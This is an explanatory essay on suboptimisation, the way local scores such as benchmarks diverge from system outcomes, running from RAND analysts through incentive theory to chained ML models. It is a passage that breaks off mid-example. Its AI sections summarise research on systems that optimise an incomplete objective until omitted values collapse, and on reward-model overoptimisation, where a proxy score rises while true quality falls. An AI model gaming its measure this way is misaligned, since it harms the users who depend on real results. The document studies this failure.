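# Suboptimisation in AI development: when local scores and system outcomes diverge

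## What suboptimisation is

A machinery manufacturer asks its delivery department to get spare parts to every customer within 48 hours, as cheaply as it can. The department buys a fleet of trucks, and its own costs fall. But the spare parts used to share railway cars with the firm's other goods. Those goods now travel in partly full cars, and the firm's total freight bill goes up.

Suboptimisation means optimising one part of a system by that part's own measure. This does not generally optimise the whole system and can harm it. A subsystem is any part that people build, measure or manage separately, such as one department, one AI model or one stage of work. The system-level outcome is the result the whole system exists to produce, in this case the firm's profit. The system boundary is the line between what an evaluation counts as part of the system and what it leaves out. The delivery department,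 for example, counted its trucks but left out the railway cars.

Suboptimisation is optimisation at a level below the whole, such as by one department of a firm. It does not mean "suboptimal", because a department's suboptimisation can only benefit the firm in some cases. In AI development, the question of whether local improvement helps the whole arises whenever a laboratory raises a model's score on a test and hopes that its users will get better results.

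### One feedback loop inside another

Optimising by a measure means running a feedback loop, like the one a thermostat uses to heat a room. Someone sets a target of 20 degrees, and a sensor measures the air at 17. The comparator, which compares the measurement with the target, detects a shortfall of three degrees. The correction is to switch on the boiler, and the effect on the world is a warmer room. The sensor then measures the warmer air, and the loop repeats.

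A laboratory that wants a model to write better software follows the same steps. Its target might be to pass 80 per cent of a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks and rules for scoring them. Engineers measure the model's performance by running it inside a harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions. Suppose it passes 72 per cent. The comparator is the benchmark together with its 80 per cent target; the term covers any test, score or target that people use to correct or select a part. The developers then train the model on more problems of the kind it failed, or train several versions and keep the one with the best score. The effect is a changed model, which they run through the benchmark again.

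The laboratory's loop is part of a larger one. A software firm pays for the model because it wants to give its customers working software. Its programmers use the model on real projects, which is called deployment. The model's output there is a pull request (a proposed change to a software project), which a maintainer, the person responsible for the project, reviews and then merges or rejects. The firm can measure how many pull requests its maintainers merge and how many faults customers report months afterwards. If the results are poor, it can keep the model to simpler jobs, change supplier, or tell the laboratory that the benchmark tests the wrong things. To the firm, the laboratory's entire loop, including its target, is one component that it can adjust or replace.

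The laboratory's feedback loop corrects only what the benchmark records. Suppose a new round of training makes the model pass more tests but also makes its code longer and harder to review. The developers see the improved test results within a day. Maintainers at another company do the extra reviewing, and the developers learn of it only if someone there measures it and tells them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has asked maintainers to judge code that had already passed an automatic test, which is one way to get both kinds of feedback at once.

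### Where the idea comes from

The idea developed at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force after the Second World War. In 1950 a RAND team under Edwin Paxson finished a large study of which bomber to build. It recommended a turboprop, partly because that aircraft did the most damage to Soviet industry per pound of aircraft lost, but the Air Force rejected the recommendation. *Analytic Criteria for Judgments, Decisions, and Assessments* (Watts, 2017) traces the argument that followed to an internal RAND paper of January 1951. Its six authors held that ratios of physical output to physical input would normally pick an economically inefficient system. They thought the ideal test would be a complete measure of social benefit, but nobody knew how to construct one, so analysts had to fall back on "suboptimizing procedures which give incomplete answers".

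Watts cites an example of how ratios go wrong from a later text by the RAND economist Roland McKean. One bombing system would destroy 10 targets for $1 billion, and another would destroy 200 targets for $50 billion. The cheaper system destroys more targets per billion dollars, ten against four, but it might, in McKean's words, "merely invite and lose a war inexpensively".

Charles Hitch, who headed RAND's economics division, raised the issue with the new profession of operations research, which applies scientific method to choosing between courses of action. In *Sub-Optimization in Operations Problems*, Hitch (1953) complained that analysts usually settled on the first plausible measure that came to mind. He wrote that calculating with the wrong criterion amounts to answering the wrong question.

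Hitch (1955), in *An Appreciation of Systems Analysis*, argued that analysts could not escape suboptimisation by studying everything at once. A bomber programme has at least ten interdependent variables, including speed, range, altitude, bases and enemy defences. If each can take only two values, there are more than 1,000 combinations to compare. With four values each, there are more than a million, and all of them need data. So the analyst optimises one part of the problem.

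McKean's (1953) lecture, *Sub-Optimization Criteria and Operations Research*, elaborates on Hitch's article and is the source of the delivery department in the opening example. It also gives an administrative reason for sub-optimisation, which is that top management cannot make every decision. Top management divides the firm into departments, the departments choose from narrower lists of options, and so on down to the foreman. McKean defines sub-optimisation as choosing from a relatively narrow list of options at an administrative level other than the highest. Even a single person does it by fixing a budget for clothes and only later choosing a suit.

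The criterion that the lower level uses is therefore important. McKean listed some that sound sensible but can still cost the firm money: sales per dollar of selling expense, production cost per unit, and the number of rejected pieces per month. He gave no figures, so the ones here are invented. Suppose a sales department spends $100,000 and brings in $1 million of sales, a ratio of 10. If it drops every customer who takes effort to win, it might spend $20,000 and sell $400,000, a ratio of 20. If the firm keeps 30 cents of each dollar of sales before selling expenses, its profit falls from $200,000 to $100,000, even though the department's ratio has doubled and nobody has miscalculated or lied.

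Hitch's best illustration is in *Professor Koopman on Fallacies* (Hitch, 1956), which discusses a proposal to judge convoy escorts by how well they prevent enemy submarines from getting through their screen. He observed that the surest way to minimise penetrations is probably to keep every ship in harbour. If that is ruled out, extremely dense screens score best. But dense screens mean few screens, and with few screens it is doubtful whether enough shipping can cross the Atlantic, which was the purpose of the escorts. His practical rule was to distrust any criterion that needs one constraint after another to prevent absurd results.

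Hitch also described a case from RAND's work on air defence. Air Force doctrine gave certain interceptors, the fighters that go up to meet enemy bombers, enough armament for an estimated 50 per cent chance of destroying a bomber once they had intercepted it. Experienced officers thought this excellent by the standards of the last war. Hitch reported that when RAND costed the whole system, buying the interceptors and getting them into firing position cost so much that even the most lavish armament scarcely changed the total. More armament would raise the chance of a kill by nearly 50 per cent, while the added weight would reduce the aircraft's performance by about 5 per cent. This is RAND's account of its own success, and it rests on estimates rather than combat, but it is easy to see why economising on a cheap component makes little sense when an expensive system depends on it.

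Hitch still saw a place for narrow work. Anything an analyst adds to a study pushes something else out, and almost all scientific and technical progress, he thought, had come from people "wearing blinders". Some problems can safely be studied on their own. Once the Air Force had decided to keep part of its bomber force at home, for instance, analysts could compare bigger bombers with refuelling in the air by asking which destroyed more targets for the same budget. They could not settle whether to have overseas bases at all in the same way, because bases had political and strategic consequences far outside the bomber command. Hitch said the whole point of his 1953 article was that an analyst can cut a problem down to a workable size and still reach valid conclusions, provided that the low-level criterion is consistent with the objectives above it. In *On the Choice of Objectives in Systems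 Studies* (1960), he put more weight on that condition, arguing that analysts may often be unable to contribute at low levels unless they also contribute at high ones.

### The cybernetic principle

The same idea has a more general form in cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines, organisms and societies. In *The problem of suboptimization*, an entry in the online reference work Principia Cybernetica Web, the systems theorist Francis Heylighen states the principle that "suboptimization in general does not lead to global optimization".

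His example is a pack of wolves. The best arrangement for any single wolf is to let the others hunt and then come and eat, but if every wolf does this, the pack starves. Wolves together can bring down a moose, which no single wolf can, so the value of one wolf's effort depends on what the others do. If the pack's catch were simply the sum of what each wolf caught alone, each wolf could maximise its own catch and the total would also be as large as possible. But when parts interact as the wolves do, the best choice for each part may not be the best choice for the whole.

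Economists recognise a closely related problem. A factory that burns soft coal pays for the coal but not for the extra laundry its neighbours must do because of the smoke. McKean compared a department inside a firm to that factory, since it bears its own costs directly and is more likely to overlook those it causes elsewhere. Benefits can be overlooked in the same way. If a firm paints advertisements on its delivery trucks, the benefit appears in the sales department's figures.

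The wolves and the delivery department differ in a way that matters for AI, though. The lazy wolf does well at the others' expense, so part of the trouble is a conflict of interest. The delivery manager may want only what is good for the firm, but he goes wrong because his measure covers only his department. Most cases in AI development look more like his. A team that improves a benchmark score usually hopes that users will benefit, but this hope doesn't broaden what the benchmark measures.

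The principle is also weaker than it may sound. The wording "in general does not" removes a guarantee but does not imply harm in any particular case. *Suboptimization*, a glossary entry from the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis that appears on Principia Cybernetica Web, uses the example of a city that improves its streetcars when the larger aim is good public transport. According to the entry, solving every such partial problem will usually not produce the best transport system, and treating the parts and their connections together would usually give a better result. Better streetcars can still be an improvement.

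### How it differs from Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is a related idea. Its popular form is that a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. For example, if developers train a model on the answers to a programming benchmark, the model's score goes up but no longer indicates how well it can program.

Suboptimisation does not require such a break, because a local measure can be accurate about its own part of the system and still mislead about the whole. The delivery department's costs really did fall. If every ship stayed in harbour, no submarines would get through the screen, and a count of zero would be accurate.

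One can often tell an inflated score from suboptimisation by retesting the component on new problems. If a coding model scores 80 per cent on the familiar benchmark but 55 per cent on new problems of the same type and difficulty, the old score was inflated, and the remedy is a better test of the same skill. If it scores 80 per cent on both and the firm's software is still no better, the skill is genuine, and the problem lies in what happens to the code after the model writes it. A harder benchmark of the same kind would not help. A project can have both faults, and some writers use the term "Goodhart's law" loosely to cover both.

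### Three findings that need different evidence

Studies that compare a local score with a system-level outcome can find a level gap, an attenuated gain or a reversal. In a level gap, the local score is higher than the matching system-level result, though both may be rising. In an attenuated gain, improving the local score improves the outcome by a smaller amount. In a reversal, the local score improves but the outcome gets worse, which is the strict case of harmful suboptimisation. The invented figures below all describe a coding model that now passes 80 per cent of a benchmark and gets 50 per cent of its pull requests merged.

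| Finding | Benchmark score | Pull requests merged |
|---|---|---|
| Level gap | 80% now | 50% now |
| Attenuated gain | 60% before, 80% now | 45% before, 50% now |
| Reversal | 60% before, 80% now | 55% before, 50% now |

A level gap alone does not show that pursuing the score did any harm. The figures of 80 and 50 per cent are the same in every row, and they also fit a fourth history, in which the model used to pass 60 per cent and got 30 per cent merged. In that history both figures rose by 20 points, so the gap stayed at 30. Somebody who sees only today's figures cannot tell this improvement from the reversal. The gap is still useful to a buyer, because it shows that the benchmark score should not be read as a forecast of merged code.

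Figures from two dates are better, but they do not show what caused the change. Programmers who come to trust a model may give it harder jobs, so its merge rate can fall even though the model has improved on every kind of job. To attribute a decline to the pursuit of the score, researchers have to estimate what would have happened without that pursuit, for example by giving the old and new models the same work. McKean defined the cost of a programme as whatever one gives up to have it. A laboratory that spends six months on a benchmark gives up whatever else its engineers could have done for users in that time, and no comparison of the two models will reveal that cost.

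## When a better local score helps the whole

A local score is safe to pursue if every change that raises it also raises the value of the whole system. Write L for the local score and G for the system's value, and let a and b be two things that a part could do while everything else stays the same. The condition is:

L(b) > L(a) implies G(b) > G(a), for every a and b open to the part.

The condition concerns only the direction of change, so a part that raises its score by 50 points and the system's value only slightly still satisfies it. It rules out reversals but allows attenuated gains and level gaps. A useless score that stays the same whatever the part does also satisfies it, because no change raises the score, and pursuing it does neither harm nor good. Wolpert and Tumer (2011), in *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox*, use a stricter version that excludes such scores,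 calling a system "factored" when a change in any one part raises that part's own reward if and only if it raises G.

When the system's value is the sum of the parts' scores, the condition holds if no part affects another part's score. Wolpert and Tumer give an example in which the parts do affect each other, a road network where two routes connect a pair of towns. Each route has a narrow stretch, which delays every driver by 10 times the number of drivers on it, and a wide stretch, which delays them by 50 plus the number of drivers on it. Six drivers split evenly between the routes, so each has a total delay of 30 + 53 = 83. A short new road then lets drivers use both narrow stretches and skip the wide ones. It adds a delay of 10 plus the number of drivers on it. A driver alone on the network would now have a total delay of 31, down from 61.

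With six drivers, three on each route, one driver leaves the first route for the new road and lowers his cost from 83 to 81. This puts a fourth car on the second route's narrow stretch, which raises the cost to 93 for each of the three drivers on that route. One of them then switches to the new road, which lowers his cost to 92. Each path now has two drivers, every driver's cost is 92, and nobody can do better by switching alone. The new road has made all six worse off, an effect known as Braess' paradox. This happened even though each driver measured his own cost correctly and the total cost was exactly the sum of the six.

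### Difference rewards

Wolpert and Tumer's remedy is to give each part a reward that includes its effect on the others. For part i it is

Dᵢ = G(z) − G(z without i's contribution),

where z stands for what all the parts do. They named it the "wonderful life utility", after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees what his town would have been like if he had never lived. For the first driver who considers the new road, the sums come out as follows. G is the total cost with a minus sign, since less cost is better.

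| | Stays on old route | Takes new road |
|---|---|---|
| Driver's own cost | 83 | 81 |
| Total cost for all six | 498 | 524 |
| Total cost of the other five if he were absent | 393 | 393 |
| His difference reward | −105 | −131 |

Switching to the new road would lower his own cost by 2 but raise the total by 26, so his difference reward is 26 higher on the old route.

This always works because the second term of Dᵢ leaves out whatever i does, so it stays the same when i changes its behaviour (393 in both columns). Any change in Dᵢ must therefore come from the first term, which is G itself. By the same reasoning, any quantity that depends only on the other parts can be subtracted from G, according to *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates*.

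Rewarding every part with G itself, with nothing subtracted, also meets the condition, but it makes learning hard. If a thousand routers, the machines that direct traffic in a data network, are all rewarded for the performance of the whole network, a router's reward may fall after it makes a good choice because of what the other 999 did. Subtracting the second term removes much of that noise, but generally not all of it. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* states that a system cannot in general be factored and also give every part a reward that depends only on its own action.

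Wolpert and Tumer tested the idea in simulated data networks. They compared routers that learned from an approximate difference reward with routers that each sent their data by the lowest-cost path for that data. The lowest-cost-path routers knew the recent load on every router, while the learning routers had to estimate costs from experience. Despite this advantage, their cost per packet was up to 32 per cent higher than that of the learning routers, which almost always avoided Braess' paradox.

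The method requires calculating G, even for a situation that never occurred. If other parts react to what i does, the second term must leave out their reactions too, or it will change with i's behaviour and the proof will fail. Wolpert and Tumer therefore remove everything that i's action affects, both at the time and later. In their simulations they could only guess at what those effects were, and they describe their guess as rather poor, so the rewards that performed well were not exactly factored.

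The guarantee also covers only one part changing at a time. Suppose two teams exchange data in an old format. The system is worth 10 if both keep it, 15 if both move to a new format, and nothing if only one moves. Rewarding both teams with G satisfies the condition perfectly, yet neither team will move first, and the system stays at 10. (These figures are invented, as are those in the examples below unless a source is named.)

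### Ten hours of work

A single person can run into the same problem. An engineer has ten hours to spend on a coding model. She spends x hours on skills that a benchmark tests and the other y = 10 − x on something it doesn't test, such as making the model's code easy to review. Suppose the value of the result is x times y, so each kind of work is worthless without the other. The benchmark score rises with x.

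| Tested work, x | Untested work, y | Value, xy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 |
| 8 | 2 | 16 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

Increasing the tested work from 2 hours to 5 raises both the score and the value. Increasing it from 5 hours to 8 raises the score by the same amount again, but the value falls back to its level at 2 hours. The alignment condition therefore holds below five hours and fails above, even though the benchmark is the same throughout.

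The gains shrink well before they turn into losses. The first hour of tested work adds 9 to the value, while the fifth adds only 1, raising it from 24 to 25. A team that checked its results at one hour and again at five would see that both the score and the value had risen. It would have good evidence that the benchmark had been a useful guide, and no reason to expect the sixth hour to lower the value unless it noticed how little the fifth had added.

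The value falls in the example for two reasons. First, the two kinds of work share the same hours, so tested work displaces untested work. If somebody else did the untested work and y stayed at 5, the value would be 5x, and a higher score would always raise it. Second, the fall depends on how the two kinds of work combine. If the value were 2x + y, it would equal 10 + x, and the engineer could spend all ten hours on tested work without harm. If it were x + 2y, it would equal 20 − x, and tested work would lower the value from the first hour.

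### Prices for what the parts share

Where parts compete for a scarce resource, an older solution from economics is to charge them for using it. Hitch had proposed a "Golden Rule" for allocating scarce resources, and Marshall (1953), in *A Mathematical Note on Sub-Optimization*, proved the theorem behind it for a simple case. For a more general case, he referred readers to Kenneth Arrow's work on welfare economics. The result is usually stated this way: separate decisions can add up to the best overall plan if each part pays the right price for what it shares with the others.

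Suppose two departments share ten hours of an expert's time. The first produces a value of 20x − x² from x hours, and the second produces 12y − y² from y hours. If the time is free, they ask for 10 and 6 hours, which is more than the expert has. If the firm charges 6 per hour, they ask for 7 and 3, which uses exactly ten hours and produces a total value of 118, the highest possible. At that division, a little more time would add value at a rate of 6 per hour in either department, so a manager who takes it pays what the other department loses.

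Seen this way, McKean's delivery department went wrong because nobody charged it for the space it left empty in the railway cars.

The arithmetic relies on diminishing returns, where each further hour adds less than the one before. Marglin (1963), in *Decentralized Resource Allocation with a Modicum of Increasing Returns*, called this the usual assumption and looked for ways to relax it. If the departments instead produce x² and y², the best plan gives all ten hours to one of them, for a value of 100, while an even split yields 50. At any price below 10 both departments want all ten hours, and at any price above 10 neither wants any. At exactly 10 each is indifferent between taking all ten and taking none, so the price doesn't determine which one should have the expert.

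Indifference also causes trouble in simpler cases. If a department gains exactly 6 from every hour and the price is 6 an hour, it has no reason to choose the number of hours that suits the firm. *Decomposition, Pricing for Decentralization and External Economies* (Baumol and Fabian, 1964) dealt with linear problems, where returns are constant in this way. It showed how a firm can calculate internal prices even when divisions help or hurt one another, but also that in many cases no prices will lead divisions acting independently to choose what is best for the company. A later reply, *A Note on the Possibility of Decentralization*, disputed the paper's further claim that the best plan for the whole is not generally best for each sector. Both papers may be largely right, because the best overall plan can be among several that a division rates as equally good, and the division may still pick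 another.

### When somebody is working against the system

A centre that sets prices must still find the right price or, equivalently, the right split of resources. *On Suboptimization* (Danskin, 1966) starts from a case Danskin considered trivial, in which the value of the whole is the sum of what two groups produce. If the best overall plan gives the first group 40 per cent of the resources, then that group's part of the plan is also the best use of that 40 per cent on its own. An analyst can therefore solve each group's problem separately for every possible split and then choose the best split.

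His counterexample adds an opponent. One side divides a fixed amount of resources among three systems to get the most out of them. The other side sees this division, then allocates its own resources to leave the first side as little as possible. When the problem is solved as a whole, the first side puts 0.465 of its resources into system one, none into system two and 0.535 into system three. The opponent responds with 0.615, none and 0.385, respectively.

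Danskin then analysed systems one and two separately, using the totals that the full solution had assigned them, 0.465 for the first side and 0.615 for the opponent. The separate analysis puts 0.434 into system one and 0.031 into system two. This is correct for the separate problem but not for the whole, in which system two gets nothing. The answers differ because the separate problem keeps the opponent's 0.615 within the two systems, while in the full problem he can move resources in from system three whenever the allocation between the two systems means that doing so benefits him.

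Danskin showed that one can still work piece by piece, even against an opponent, when the contest has a stable solution, in which neither side would gain from changing its allocation after seeing the other's. In the version published as a journal letter in 1968, also called *On Suboptimization*, he wrote that the method fails when moving first puts a side at a disadvantage. A company that protects its login page and its payment system in two separate projects is often in that position, because attackers can study the finished defences before deciding where to put their effort.

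### Paying for the part that can be measured

So far the parts have needed only the right score or price. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), Bengt Holmstrom and Paul Milgrom consider an employer who can't measure some of the work at all. They begin with the argument over paying teachers by their pupils' test results. Supporters expected such teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to drop curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favour of the basic skills tested. A model with only one kind of effort can't represent the opponents' worry, because it includes no other work for the teacher to neglect.

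In one of their models, a homeowner hires a contractor. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not the contractor's courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice. The model assumes that the contractor has one stock of attention and doesn't mind how he divides it, that he will willingly do some work without a bonus, and that the job is worth nothing to the homeowner if the contractor gives the unmeasured side no attention. Under those assumptions, among contracts that pay a flat sum plus a fixed rate per unit of measured performance, the best one has no bonus for finishing on time.

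The proof has three cases. If the bonus for speed is positive, the contractor earns more by working faster but not by taking care, so he puts all his attention into speed and the job is worth nothing. If the bonus is negative, he neglects speed and works less in total, which is also worse than paying no bonus. If there is no bonus, only a flat fee, he is indifferent between speed and care, so he is willing to divide his time as the homeowner asks.

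The ten-hour example fits this result. If the engineer minds only how long she works in total, paying her even a penny for each tested hour leads her to spend all ten hours on x, and the value is zero. With a flat salary and a request to split the time evenly, the value is 25.

That result is so extreme because hours move between tasks at no cost. Holmstrom and Milgrom also analyse a version in which they don't. If chance does not affect the measurements, or the worker does not mind risk, the best bonus for a unit of measured work is

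B₁ − B₂ × k,

where B₁ and B₂ are what another unit of measured and of unmeasured work is worth to the employer, and k is the amount of unmeasured work a person drops for each extra unit of measured work. Say both are worth 10. If a teacher drops half a unit of the unmeasured work, the right bonus is 5. If she drops more than a full unit, it is negative, and the employer should discourage the measured work although that work is valuable in itself. But k can also be negative. Perhaps pupils who have mastered the basics are easier to teach to think, so that she does half a unit more of the unmeasured work. The right bonus is then 15, more than the measured work is worth alone.

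Whether a benchmark helps or harms therefore depends partly on k. Researchers can investigate k by checking whether engineers who spend a month on test scores neglect everything else, or whether some of the other work becomes easier. The answer could differ between laboratories, even with the same benchmark.

Holmstrom and Milgrom point to some contracts that fit their theory. Home remodelling contracts seldom reward punctuality, although delays are common and unpleasant, while commercial construction contracts often do. They attribute this to commercial buyers' greater ability to specify and check quality. Among electronics firms, the difficulty of measuring individual sales was the best predictor of whether a firm employed its own salespeople. These patterns are consistent with the theory, but they don't show that measurement caused them. Holmstrom and Milgrom also note that remodelling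 contracts may lack punctuality clauses because homeowners keep changing the design.

### How much a distorted measure costs

Many measures are imperfect without ruining the work. *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) describes a performance measure by its distortion and its risk. Distortion is how far the measure points away from what the employer values, which a simple model represents as the angle between the two. Risk is how much the measure varies for reasons outside the worker's control.

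A worker chooses how much effort to put into each of several tasks, and the list a holds those amounts. The list f holds the value of a unit of effort on each task, so the total value is f·a, the sum of each amount of effort times its value per unit. The list g holds how far a unit of effort on each task moves the measure, so the measure equals g·a. Effort costs the worker ½|a|², half the sum of the squared efforts. The employer pays a bonus of s for each point of the measure. The model leaves out risk for now.

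1. The worker maximises pay minus cost, s(g·a) − ½|a|². The best choice is a = sg. A stronger bonus gets more effort out of him, always in the direction of g.
2. The surplus, value minus the cost of effort, is then s(f·g) − ½s²|g|².
3. The best bonus for the employer to set is s = (f·g)/|g|², which gives a surplus of (f·g)²/(2|g|²).
4. If the employer could direct effort perfectly, the worker would choose a = f, for a surplus of ½|f|².
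5. Dividing the result of step 3 by that of step 4 gives (f·g)²/(|f|²|g|²). This is cos²θ, where θ is the angle between f and g.

If two tasks are equally valuable, f = (1, 1), and a measure records only the first, g = (1, 0), the best bonus is 1. The worker then puts one unit of effort into the first task and none into the second, which produces a value of 1 at a cost of ½ and leaves a surplus of ½. One unit of effort on each task would produce a value of 2 at a cost of 1, for a surplus of 1. The bonus therefore achieves half of the available surplus. This share equals the squared cosine of the angle between f and g, which is 45 degrees here. At 30 degrees the share would be three quarters, and at 60 degrees one quarter.

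That surplus of one half is the most the employer can get with this measure, and it requires a bonus of 1. At a bonus of 2, the worker doubles his effort on the first task, which produces a value of 2 at a cost of 2, so the surplus is zero. At 3, the surplus is −1.5, even though the measured score rises with each increase in the bonus.

Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, derives this squared form and credits Baker with the cosine. For a risk-averse worker, he also multiplies the share by a second fraction, which shrinks as the measure gets noisier. In the example, if the worker's risk aversion times the variance of the noise equals 1, that fraction is also a half, so the employer gets a quarter of the attainable surplus.

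Half the surplus remains in this example, while none did in the ten-hour example, even though both measures ignore half of the valuable work. The difference comes from two assumptions in Baker's model. Value adds up across tasks, so the first task is worth doing without the second, and effort on one task doesn't make the other harder.

Budde shows what happens without that last assumption. In his example only the first task has any value, f = (1, 0), but the measure counts both equally, g = (1, 1). The angle is again 45 degrees, and the formula predicts a share of one half. But if doing either task makes the other easier, the true share is three quarters, because the employer would want some of the worthless task done to make the valuable one easier. If the worker dislikes risk enough, this distorted measure can even beat a perfectly aligned one, given the amounts of noise Budde assumes.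 In his view, a measure should be judged by whether the worker's resulting effort matches what the employer would want, and the angle between measure and value is only a guide to that.

The angle is also hard to calculate in practice, since it depends on f, the value of each task to the whole. People usually turn to a local measure because they don't know f.

### What happens if the optimising never stops

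The employer in Baker's model chooses how hard to push. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell model an AI system that pushes an incomplete objective as far as it will go. A person values several attributes of the world but gives the system an objective that mentions only some of them. More of any attribute is always better for the person, but always uses up more of the limited resources that all the attributes draw on. Under these assumptions, if the system keeps improving the stated objective until it settles, it drives every omitted attribute to its lowest possible level.

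The ten-hour example ends the same way, with y at zero. How bad that is depends on how the person values the missing attributes. With a value of xy, the worst outcome is 0, but a value of log x + log y would fall without limit as y approached zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give necessary and sufficient conditions under which optimising any incomplete objective for long enough makes the person's situation arbitrarily bad.

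The theorem describes the limit of optimisation, so it does not imply that the first improvements do harm. It also does not apply to an attribute missing from the objective if that attribute uses none of the shared resources. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also found that the person can do better by revising the objective while the system is optimising.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured such a rise and fall in language models. Developers often train a language model against a reward model, a second model that predicts which answers people will prefer. Gao and his colleagues used a large reward model, the gold model, in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its judgements and then optimised a language model against the smaller ones. They could then track both the score they were optimising and the gold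 model's score for the same answers.

The score from the small reward model kept climbing, while the gold score rose, levelled off and fell. One of their methods was best-of-n, which generates n answers and keeps the one that the small model scores highest. There the gold score followed the curve

d(α − βd),

where d is a measure of how far the selected answers have moved from the language model's original ones, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. The value in the ten-hour example, x(10 − x), is the same curve with α = 10 and β = 1. Training by reinforcement learning gave a curve of a different shape that also rose and then fell. With larger reward models, or more data to train them on, the gold score reached a higher peak.

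This reversal is better supported than one inferred from figures at two dates, because the experimenters changed only how hard they optimised. It is less direct evidence of suboptimisation, because the small reward models were trained to predict the gold model's score for the same answer. Their failure is closer to Goodhart's law. The gold model was also a stand-in for people, whose ratings might have started to fall earlier or later than its scores did.

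Later theory has clarified when the fall occurs. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025), Audrey Huang, Adam Block, Qinghua Liu and colleagues proved that best-of-n can do as well as any method if the original model is likely enough to produce good answers and n is chosen well, but that with an imperfect reward model it gets worse once n is too large. They also designed a more cautious selection method whose guaranteed performance does not decline as the number of candidates grows. The method still needs a reward model that is reasonably accurate, on average, about the original model's answers.

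## How improving one model can make a chain of models worse

A self-driving car with two cameras can detect pedestrians in two steps. One model compares the two pictures and estimates the distance to each point in them. A second model uses these distances and the pictures to mark where the pedestrians are. Engineers call the distance model "upstream" and the pedestrian detector "downstream", because the detector uses the distance model's output. A large product may connect thousands of models in this way.

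Training both models together would use the detector's mistakes to correct the distance model as well. *Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) gives several reasons why companies often train them separately. A cloud provider may own one of the models, so its customers can't change it. The models may run on incompatible software, or their training data may sit in different data centres. A company may update a model of its users' tastes every few hours, but it can't retrain a large language model that often. An upstream model may also have hundreds of downstream users, so it is hard to decide how much weight to give each. Each team therefore trains its own model against its own test, and the distance model's test contains no pedestrians.

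Ordinary software divides work in a similar way, usually with less trouble. A function that sorts a list has an exact specification, so a programmer can replace it with a faster one without affecting the rest of the program. A trained model has no such specification, and the models downstream of it have learned from its actual outputs, including its regular mistakes.

Wu and colleagues call an update a "self-defeating improvement" if it lowers the upstream model's own test loss (its error on a fixed set of examples) but makes at least one downstream model worse, even after retraining. If v is the old upstream model, v′ the new one, w the old downstream model and w′ the retrained one, then

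loss(v′) < loss(v), yet loss(w′) > loss(w).

This reversal breaks the alignment condition from the previous section. The retraining requirement rules out many ordinary failures. For example, if a distance model switches from feet to metres, a detector trained on feet will fail immediately, but its developers can fix this by retraining the detector.

### Where the extra error comes from

Wu and colleagues locate the damage by comparing a downstream model with the best possible model for the task. In an invented example, the best possible detector misses 5 pedestrians in every 100. The best detector that relies on this distance model misses 9. The best one of the type the team chose to train misses 14, and the one it actually trained, on a limited number of pictures, misses 20. The three error terms are the increases from each figure to the next, and the table shows them before and after an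 update to the distance model.

| Error term | Cause | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream error | The distances lack information the task requires | 4 | 2 |
| Downstream approximation error | This type of detector can't make full use of the distances | 5 | 8 |
| Downstream estimation error | The training examples are too few to find the best detector of this type | 6 | 7 |
| Total | | 15 | 17 |

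The update gives the detector better information, so the upstream error falls by 2. But the other terms rise by a total of 4, so the detector now misses 22 pedestrians instead of 20.

In other cases the upstream error rises. The upstream test may ignore mistakes that matter downstream, penalise mistakes that don't, or give too much weight to the wrong examples. Suppose an image model learns to tell cats from dogs, and a downstream model uses its internal description of each picture to identify the breed of dog. The image model can get better at its own task by giving every dog the same description, but the downstream model then can't tell a poodle from a beagle.

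Approximation error rises when the upstream model's improved output requires a different type of downstream model. Suppose a vaccine must stay between 2 and 8 degrees. An upstream model estimates the temperature of each batch, and a downstream model can learn only a single cut-off, above which it rejects the batch. The old upstream model wrongly reports frozen batches as very warm, so a cut-off at 8 degrees rejects every spoiled batch. A new upstream model correctly reports frozen batches as below zero. Spoiled batches now fall on both sides of the good ones, so no single cut-off can separate them, even if the developers retrain the downstream model.

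Estimation error comes from having too little data. In an illustration by Wu and colleagues, the downstream model has to learn a curved boundary between two groups of points from only six labelled points. After the upstream model improves, a good boundary still exists, but its shape is more complicated, and six points are too few for the downstream model to learn it.

### Two models whose errors cancel

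When a downstream model has two upstream models, part of the upstream error depends on how well those two complement each other. Wu and colleagues call this part the "upstream compatibility error". In one of their illustrations, two upstream models make opposite mistakes, and the downstream model combines their outputs into perfect predictions. If only one upstream model is corrected, the downstream predictions are no longer perfect.

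Suppose two models estimate the distance to the next car from pictures. Each is typically wrong by about 2 metres, and the size of the error varies from picture to picture. Whenever one estimate is too high, the other is too low by the same amount, so a downstream model that averages them gets every distance right. A team then replaces one of the two with a better model, whose typical error is 1 metre but is unrelated to the other model's error. The best weighted average now puts four fifths of the weight on the new model and one fifth on the old one, and its typical error is about 0.9 metres, up from zero.

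The harm in this example arises because the improvement is only partial. If the new model had been perfect, the downstream model could have copied its output.

An update can also make two upstream models too alike. If the new version of one gives exactly the same answers as the other, the downstream model loses whatever the old version added. Sculley, Holt and colleagues had already warned of this in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), based on their experience at Google. Combining models often works well because their errors are unrelated. Improving one model can therefore make the combination less accurate if that model's remaining errors are more like those of the others.

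### The driving experiment

Wu and colleagues used KITTI, a public collection of street scenes filmed from a car, to look for self-defeating improvements in a system like the one in the opening example. The upstream model estimates disparity, which is how far a point shifts between the left and right pictures. Distance equals a constant divided by disparity, so nearby things shift more than distant ones.

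As a result, the same error in disparity produces a much larger error in metres for distant objects than for near ones. If a car 10 metres away has a disparity of 40 pixels, one 50 metres away has a disparity of 8. Underestimating each disparity by one pixel puts the near car at 10.3 metres and the far car at 57 metres.

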